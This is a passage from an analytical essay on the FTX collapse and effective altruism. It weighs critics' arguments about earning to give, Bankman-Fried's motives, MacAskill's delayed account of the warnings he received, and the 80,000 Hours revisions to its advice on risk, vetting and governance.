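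But the bet in the table is legal, and the donor stakes their own fortune, as Bankman-Fried more or less did when he founded FTX. FTX's customers had never agreed to a bet, and they stood to lose their savings without sharing in the winnings. Risk neutrality can explain why someone ignores the chance of ruin, but Bankman-Fried also had to be willing to lie to the people whose money he was using. Traders who have never heard of effective altruism have done the same. In a comment quoted by the anonymous reviewer, Dustin Moskovitz compared Bankman-Fried to a rogue trader who doubles down rather than admit mistakes.

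The charge applies much more to ambitious earning to give than to the ordinary kind, because a founder decides how much of the company to gamble, whereas a salaried engineer who donates 30 percent of her salary will still be paid however risk-neutral she is.

### Charity as a source of trust

Less than two months before the collapse, the venture capital firm Sequoia, an investor in FTX, published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried, *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022). It presented him as a man who lived by a "calculus of altruistic impact" and described ethical behaviour as FTX's advantage over its competitors. Fisher wrote that he would rather trust his money to Bankman-Fried than to a fellow libertarian. Hilary Allen, a law professor quoted in Vice's *Sam Bankman-Fried Was Supposed to Be Different. He Wasn't*, said people saw him as "the responsible, brilliant crypto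 billionaire".

Some of this image was false. Lewis-Kraus (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, reported that MacAskill had repeated the familiar story of the old Toyota Corolla, the beanbag and the nine roommates. The roommates shared a $40 million penthouse in the Bahamas, and Bankman-Fried had access to a private jet. A senior member of the movement told Lewis-Kraus that these contradictions were widely known but somehow never examined. Torres argued that leaders who knew and kept quiet were lying by omission. This is a serious charge, but it concerns Bankman-Fried's public image. Knowing about the penthouse did not mean knowing about the missing deposits, and Lewis-Kraus found no evidence that the movement knew of the fraud.

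Defenders reply that Bankman-Fried deceived professionals too. Venture capital funds put about $2 billion into FTX. MacAskill told Greenberg that the backing of leading investors reassured him. He also said that even former Alameda staff who had fallen out with Bankman-Fried came to think they had misjudged him. One of them kept most of his life savings on FTX.

This reply shows that effective altruists were not unusually gullible, but Bankman-Fried's charitable image may still have done harm, because Sequoia offered his ethics as a reason to trust him in its profile of him. The anonymous reviewer calls the effect reputation laundering and gives an example from Elon Musk's text messages, in which MacAskill and a banker each sent Musk flattering articles about Bankman-Fried that mentioned effective altruism. The reviewer also warns against exaggerating the effect, because investors wanted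 a profit, and customers liked the easy interface and the chance to trade with borrowed money.

This charge has the best evidence of the four, although nobody can say how many deposits the image attracted. It is an argument against celebrating living donors, but it doesn't apply to an engineer who gives quietly from a salary and has no depositors to reassure.

### Ryan Carey's argument from inside the movement

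Ryan Carey, a long-standing effective altruist, argued in *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* (2023) that the movement contributed to the fraud in four ways and that its members were not simply victims. He repeated the argument in April 2024 in the comments on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024).

Carey's first two ways were people and resources. Most of FTX's leaders were effective altruists, and the movement supplied much of Alameda's early staff and capital. Nishad Singh, one of those leaders, had said of Alameda that "everything was EA to start with". The third was publicity, since Bankman-Fried's giving and supposed frugality served as cover. Carey put most weight on the fourth, ideology. A decade earlier, Bankman-Fried had argued on a utilitarian forum that stealing was not wrong in principle, and Carey considered his outlook an extreme variant of the movement's own. He called the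 general pattern "risky beneficentrism", meaning a wish to do as much good as possible, combined with a taste for risk and a willingness to act alone and break accepted rules.

Carey supported this with a striking calculation. Effective altruists make up roughly one millionth of the world's population, but by his count they had committed about a tenth of the largest financial frauds in history:

0.1 ÷ 0.000001 = 100,000

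By this calculation they were 100,000 times as likely as other people to commit such a fraud, and he thought the ratio might reach ten million for the movement's early members. A critic replied that the size of a fraud depends largely on luck, so the comparison should count people willing to run one. By the critic's count, at least a dozen such people emerge each year in finance alone, and the movement had produced one. The critic also estimated that 1 to 2 percent of start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, commit substantial fraud. At that base rate, even a hundredfold increase would mean that every effective altruist founder was a fraudster. In 2024 Carey repeated the comparison with the world's population and added one with start-ups, since he thought the movement accounted for less than 0.1 percent of them. The second comparison is fairer, but a single enormous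 case still can't establish a rate, though Carey did mention three other cryptocurrency crimes in and around the movement.

Another reply compared the movement to someone who lends a car to a friend, who then uses it in a robbery. The owner helped cause the robbery, but was mainly guilty of misjudging the friend. Carey agreed that most effective altruists were victims, but thought some had also been negligent. Some knew, for instance, that Bankman-Fried had dated Ellison while he was telling the public that FTX and Alameda were strictly separate. Carey's critics called this hindsight, since someone who heard about the relationship in 2021 had no obvious duty to announce it.

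A commenter named Denis, drawing on 20 years at a multinational company, objected to the whole exercise because he thought that confessing any fault would lead the public to conflate the movement with the criminal. He thought the message should be that Bankman-Fried had defrauded the movement too. This is advice about public relations and doesn't rebut Carey's factual claims. Carey's case is stronger than the critics' on people, resources and publicity, but the claim about ideology depends on what Bankman-Fried was thinking.

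### Evidence on motive

To convict Bankman-Fried, the jury had to find that he meant to deceive people. It did not have to decide why, though some of the evidence bears on that question. Ellison, who pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, told the jury that Bankman-Fried had called himself a utilitarian and had said that rules against lying and stealing did not fit into that view. She had a reason to help the prosecutors, but his forum posts from a decade earlier support her account. So does a book by his mother, a Stanford law professor, which describes him as a "take-no-prisoners" utilitarian. MacAskill recalled him saying at their first lunch that his parents had raised him to judge actions by their consequences. If his ethics made the fraud easier, he seems to have had them before anyone advised him to earn to give.

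Peter Easton, an accounting professor, testified that customers' money had paid for some or all of FTX's large donations. Morris concludes that Bankman-Fried gave money he hadn't earned. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Beck, 2026) puts the Future Fund's 2022 grants at $160 million. But that is only about 2 percent of what customers lost. Bankman-Fried may have been protecting the much larger sums he planned to give later, or he may equally have been protecting his wealth, his reputation or his friends. Any of these motives would have led him to use customers' money when lenders demanded repayment from Alameda in June 2022.

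Bankman-Fried's own statements are unreliable. Days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that it wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot". Many readers took this as proof that he had never cared about doing good. The anonymous reviewer suggests instead that he cared about consequences but thought ordinary moral rules were nonsense. Michael Lewis, who spent long periods with him for a biography, told Daugherty (2024), in *'Going Infinite' by Michael Lewis '82*, that Bankman-Fried seemed more dishonest on the witness stand than he ever had in life.

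MacAskill said in podcast interviews in 2024 that he doubted Bankman-Fried had planned a long con, because a con man probably wouldn't have sought regulation and press attention. He also doubted that Bankman-Fried had carefully calculated that theft would do the most good, since the decision made no sense on those terms. He blamed hubris, and told Greenberg that success had corrupted Bankman-Fried. He drew on the Harvard business professor Eugene Soltes, whose book *Why They Do It* describes executives who broke the law with little deliberation.

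This account is plausible and also convenient for MacAskill, because it blames one man's character. A listener who reviewed one of the interviews in *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA* sided with Carey. The listener wrote that even after the 25-year sentence, Bankman-Fried still seemed to think he had made the right decision and been unlucky. Arrogance might explain why nothing corrected his beliefs, but the beliefs themselves were dangerous.

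Morris's book *Stealing the Future* (2025) makes the fullest case that effective altruism drove the crime. Beck, reviewing it, thought its best evidence was Bankman-Fried's 20-minute speech at his sentencing, in which he defended his conduct even though remorse might have shortened his sentence. But Beck did not think Morris had shown that the movement was the dominant influence. A compulsion to gamble could explain as much, and so could a readiness to believe whatever was useful. A possible example of that readiness is the thread Bankman-Fried published from prison in early 2026, while seeking a pardon from a Republican president, on why he had become a Republican in 2022.

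## What MacAskill and 80,000 Hours said and changed

MacAskill had introduced Bankman-Fried to earning to give, and 80,000 Hours had promoted Bankman-Fried as a model. People who had followed the same advice wanted an explanation from both. 80,000 Hours revised its advice in stages over six months. MacAskill posted a short statement at once but did not give a full account until April 2024.

### MacAskill's statement and his silence

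MacAskill wrote a Twitter thread on the night of the bankruptcy and reposted it on November 12, 2022, as *A personal statement on FTX*. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda. If so, he was furious with Bankman-Fried, and ashamed if effective altruism's reputation had helped to hide a fraud. He admitted that others had worried about someone misusing the movement's ideas, and that he had thought the danger speculative. Readers immediately asked about his own role, and he answered 17 months later.

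MacAskill explained in an April 2024 forum post why he had taken so long to speak publicly about FTX. His legal advisers opposed any public comment. They expected the situation to be clearer by January 2023, then kept moving the date. By March 2023 he felt able to speak and had a post ready, but Effective Ventures, on whose board he sat, had hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. Mintz feared that publishing his account would affect what other witnesses said. As he remembers it, the firm told him that his draft was on the borderline of what would make it consider resigning. The investigation was over by December 2023, and he recorded two podcast interviews in March 2024. He still didn't know whether staying silent had been right.

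This is believable, but it is a stronger reason for silence from his point of view than from the movement's. One commenter on the post had little doubt that silence was good advice for MacAskill personally, but thought that lawyers advising a charity would give too little weight to what a community loses when its members don't know whom to trust. In the meantime, TIME had reported that people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried years earlier, and he apologised for taking so long to respond.

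### What he had heard about Bankman-Fried

The warnings went back to early 2018, when much of Alameda's management left. MacAskill describes a management dispute in which dissatisfied staff, after the company had started to lose money, offered to buy Bankman-Fried out and said they would leave if he didn't accept. He refused. MacAskill says he heard about it afterwards, mainly from people who had left or reduced their investment. Bankman-Fried was then on the US board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity MacAskill had co-founded. MacAskill asked the investor closest to the dispute whether to remove him from the board, and the investor saw no need. Bankman-Fried agreed to step down in 2019, when the charity began reforming its board.

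The people who left had expected Alameda to fail. When it later succeeded, MacAskill and several of them concluded that the complaints had been mistaken or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Some former critics had advised the Future Fund or accepted its grants. Another commenter thought this proved little, because anyone who stayed close to FTX could also benefit from its money.

TIME's account, which readers quoted under the post, describes more serious complaints. Bankman-Fried's colleagues had written a document accusing him of misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor performance. It said he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". According to four people who knew of the conversations, Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty. A reader asked MacAskill why he had mentioned only complaints about competence,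 but he appears not to have replied.

Another reader argued that the dispute had always been about ethics, specifically whether to tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million. Ben West, who was among those who resigned, checked the agenda for the resignation meeting and found no such item. West complained instead that Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their one-to-one meetings. He recalled that Alameda earned less in that period than it would have by holding bitcoin. Still, he wasn't sure he would call the dispute benign. His evidence supports MacAskill on why some of the staff left, but it doesn't show what Mac Aulay told MacAskill.

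TIME also quoted Naia Bouscal, a close friend of Mac Aulay's, as saying that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a conversation in late 2018. MacAskill told Greenberg that he had since contacted the person concerned, and that she agreed the conversation had been tense but didn't think he had meant to intimidate her. He remembered it as about something other than Alameda. One reader found this hard to believe, because nobody seemed to have anything to gain by lying to TIME about it.

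It matters which account is right because FTX's success could disprove a warning that the company would soon go broke, but not a warning that its founder lied to investors. Lies may have helped it raise the money. If TIME's sources are right, MacAskill set aside a warning of the second kind, which nothing after 2018 had disproved.

Separately, one commenter estimated in November 2021 that FTX had a 10 percent chance per year of losing customers' money, and he lowered the estimate to 5 percent in March 2022. He had hacks and bad investments in mind, not fraud. He told someone about his concerns, which included reckless spending to prop up the price of FTX's own tokens, but later found that the person had forgotten most of them. He lost some of his own savings in the bankruptcy.

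MacAskill came closest to suspicion in September 2022. On a visit to the Bahamas, he learned from Michael Lewis, Bankman-Fried's biographer, that FTX was trying to raise money in Saudi Arabia. He found this odd and asked Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether the company was in trouble. Singh said no, though he had allegedly known about the missing money for some time. He later pleaded guilty to fraud.

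### MacAskill's regrets and lessons

MacAskill wrote that he was horrified to have introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, and that he hated having helped Bankman-Fried's reputation. He thinks he was too quick to trust anyone who seemed to belong to the movement. He now assumes that effective altruists are about as honest as other people unless he has good evidence otherwise.

He gave Greenberg figures from West's analysis of people who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to donate at least half their wealth. About 40 percent had been accused of some kind of scandal, 10 percent had lost a civil or criminal case over money, and 4 percent had spent at least a night in prison. These figures show that a promise to give is poor evidence of honesty, but without the same figures for billionaires who never signed, we can't tell whether signers are better or worse than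 their peers.

MacAskill's main practical lesson is to look at how a company is run before judging its founder's character. FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. He thinks knowing this would have helped far more than pooling opinions of Bankman-Fried, which were mixed. Greenberg put more weight on character and suggested that certain traits might make a person in such a position five or ten times as likely to commit a huge fraud. MacAskill thought that was probably right, but said such traits are hard to measure, while anyone can find out whether a company has a board.

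MacAskill also regrets holding too many positions. When FTX failed, he sat on the board of Effective Ventures, advised the Future Fund and was the movement's best-known advocate. The board and adviser roles prevented him from acting as an advocate. He wishes he had left the board by 2017 or 2018, and has said he will stay off boards for a while.

He compared other effective altruists to drivers in a 30 mph zone where nearly everyone drives at 35. He said they should now drive at 30, because people trust them less than before. A commenter objected that Bankman-Fried had been driving at 60, and that the lesson was to learn to stop people like him. In the commenter's view, most effective altruists had already been reasonably careful, and more caution on their part would not have protected FTX customers.

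MacAskill would now present doing good as one part of a decent life, alongside honesty, integrity and humility, which he used to mention almost as an afterthought. In the Making Sense episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, host Sam Harris asked whether the collapse had forced a rethink of principles such as earning to give. MacAskill replied that the fraud had happened in spite of effective altruism and that its principles were as sound as ever. He still recommended giving away part of one's income, as more than 9,000 people had pledged to do. This is a more modest recommendation than earning to give, since a teacher can donate 10 percent of their salary without choosing a job for the money.

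### 80,000 Hours' first response

80,000 Hours, which was also part of Effective Ventures, changed its advice before the investigation ended. In *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022), published on November 17, it acknowledged that it had celebrated Bankman-Fried and had written about encouraging him to earn to give. It began removing passages that praised him and kept some others for the record. On November 30 it added that it had removed its links to the Future Fund, which it had recommended as a place to work or apply for money.

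80,000 Hours left its April 2022 interview with Bankman-Fried online. It added an introduction, which Wiblin recorded on December 1, and a link to Wiblin's later clarifications about risk and diminishing returns, the two ideas behind Bankman-Fried's case for large gambles (80,000 Hours, 2022). In *Our mistakes*, the organisation called featuring him so prominently "a mistake we deeply regret". Benjamin Todd made a similar admission in a forum post, *I think I made a mistake to publicly affiliate 80,000 Hours*.

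### The revisions of May 2023

In May 2023, 80,000 Hours published a list of what it had changed and why. It stood by the vast majority of its advice. In its guide to earning to give, it now presented Bankman-Fried as a warning and discussed at greater length how a high-earning career can do harm or corrupt people. It had become more sceptical of ambitious earning to give, though it still thought people could do good that way with the right safeguards.

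80,000 Hours' new advice on risk was to limit a plan's downsides before pursuing its upsides, which differs from maximising the average result. For example, the founder of an exchange who followed this advice would keep customers' money in separate accounts to remove the danger to them, even if that halved what the founder might earn for charity.

| Chance | Money mixed together | Money kept separate |
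|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 billion for charity | $5 billion for charity |
| 10% | Customers lose $8 billion | No gain or loss |
| 70% | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |
| Average | $1.2 billion gain | $1 billion gain |

A founder who looks only at the average outcome, and counts a dollar lost by customers the same as a dollar gained for charity, mixes the money. Limiting the downside first means keeping the money separate and giving up $200 million of expected gain. Mixing it without telling customers would also be fraud, so the founder should reject that option before calculating the expected gain.

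80,000 Hours also toned down its language about maximising, describing doing good as one important goal among several and writing about doing "more" good instead of the "most". Its staff disagreed on the details, but they generally thought it plausible that naive maximising, the pursuit of one measure of good at the expense of ordinary moral rules and safeguards, had contributed to the decisions at FTX. If that is right, the softer wording might help with readers who are still forming their views. It probably wouldn't have changed Bankman-Fried's views, because he was a utilitarian before he met MacAskill.

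80,000 Hours also began vetting the people it profiles more carefully and put slightly less emphasis on getting involved with the effective altruism community.

80,000 Hours made one change partly because FTX's money had gone. It moved founding new projects out of its "priority paths", the careers it recommends most highly, and into a category for high-impact but especially competitive careers. The other reason was that so many new projects had started recently that one more would probably add less. The funding shortage also made donors more valuable, but 80,000 Hours did not list any stronger recommendation to earn to give.

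### The advice in 2026

In its current guide, 80,000 Hours advises against taking a harmful job even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm, and says readers who think they are an exception almost certainly aren't. It also advises readers in any job to avoid anything that seems clearly wrong by common sense, however much it would let them donate.

Other safeguards are meant to help donors stick to their plans. 80,000 Hours suggests making a public pledge, spending time with other people who give, and working in an industry where giving doesn't seem strange. It says it used to worry a lot that people would earn the money and never donate, but that over ten years it has seen many follow through.

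80,000 Hours also advises anyone who might become extremely rich to have trusted advisers who are strong-willed enough to challenge them, and formal corporate governance as a check on bad decisions. It says they should plan in advance how to distribute the money, ideally by handing over some of the decisions or sharing them among several people. 80,000 Hours is unsure how much to recommend this path, but it doesn't advise everyone to avoid it, because some careers might allow a person to donate hundreds of times more than others.

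Much of the guide is similar to what 80,000 Hours published before the collapse. Earning to give is still an option, but not the top recommendation for most readers. The guide lists founding a technology start-up and quantitative trading, both of which Bankman-Fried did, as particularly high-earning paths.

The guide is also slightly out of date about Bankman-Fried, its main example of what can go wrong. In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still said there that he "is now charged with fraud", although a jury had convicted him in 2023 and he had lost his appeal in June 2026. A footnote uses Open Philanthropy's new name, so someone has edited the guide more recently without correcting that sentence.

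Todd published *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* in May 2026, and his interviews about it suggest that he has not changed his position on earning to give. When asked on EconTalk (2026) whether Jeff Bezos had lived a worthwhile life by making books cheaper, he said that Bezos could have far more impact by using his fortune effectively, and mentioned that he also discusses earning to give.

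But the emphasis has moved towards AI and direct work. Qureshi (2026) interviewed Todd the next day for the 80,000 Hours podcast, where Todd mostly discussed how people could move into AI-related roles within months. He listed donating as one of three ways to help without changing careers, along with spreading ideas and building political will. His example was METR, which had about 30 promising projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. A donation would help there only if METR could find people to hire.

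### Which safeguards would have stopped Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried already knew the rule against doing wrong for a good cause. MacAskill told Greenberg that, before FTX existed, someone shared on Facebook an old essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which argues that people should not let ends justify means. Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious and asked why anyone was sharing it. Advice to avoid plainly wrong acts depends on the reader's goodwill, as does advice to choose a harmless job. An exchange that keeps its customers' money safe is a legitimate business, so he could have founded FTX without going against either piece of advice.

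A public pledge would not have helped either. He had taken one in 2016, but it committed him to giving money away and did not restrict how he made it. A pledge protects charities from a donor who turns selfish, but it does nothing for customers. A founder who has promised a fortune to good causes may feel he has even more reason to protect that fortune.

Bankman-Fried also had strong-willed people around him in 2018. They told him to sell or they would leave, and he let them go. By 2022 his closest colleagues were taking part in the fraud. Advisers can object and resign, but they can't stop a transfer of money without some formal power over the company.

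Sharing control of the donations would have come too late to affect where the money came from. The Future Fund had already spread out decisions about who received it by giving more than 100 people their own grant budgets.

Formal governance is the 80,000 Hours recommendation most likely to restrain an unwilling founder. The board needs the power to dismiss the founder, and someone independent has to control customers' accounts. Weaker measures may only create false confidence. For example, the commenter who lowered his estimate of the danger in 2022 did so partly because FTX had passed an audit.

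But 80,000 Hours can only advise a founder to set up such a board, and Bankman-Fried chose not to have one. Investors and regulators can require one, and charities could make it a condition of accepting a very large gift. 80,000 Hours said it supported better governance across the movement, but it aimed its revisions at individuals because its written advice is mainly about personal career choices.

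80,000 Hours can apply its stricter vetting without a founder's consent. If it had looked into the 2018 dispute before promoting Bankman-Fried, it might have found the document his colleagues wrote about him, but it might also have accepted the same reassurances as MacAskill. Even if it had refused to feature him, he would still have had access to customer deposits, though fewer people might have trusted him with their money.
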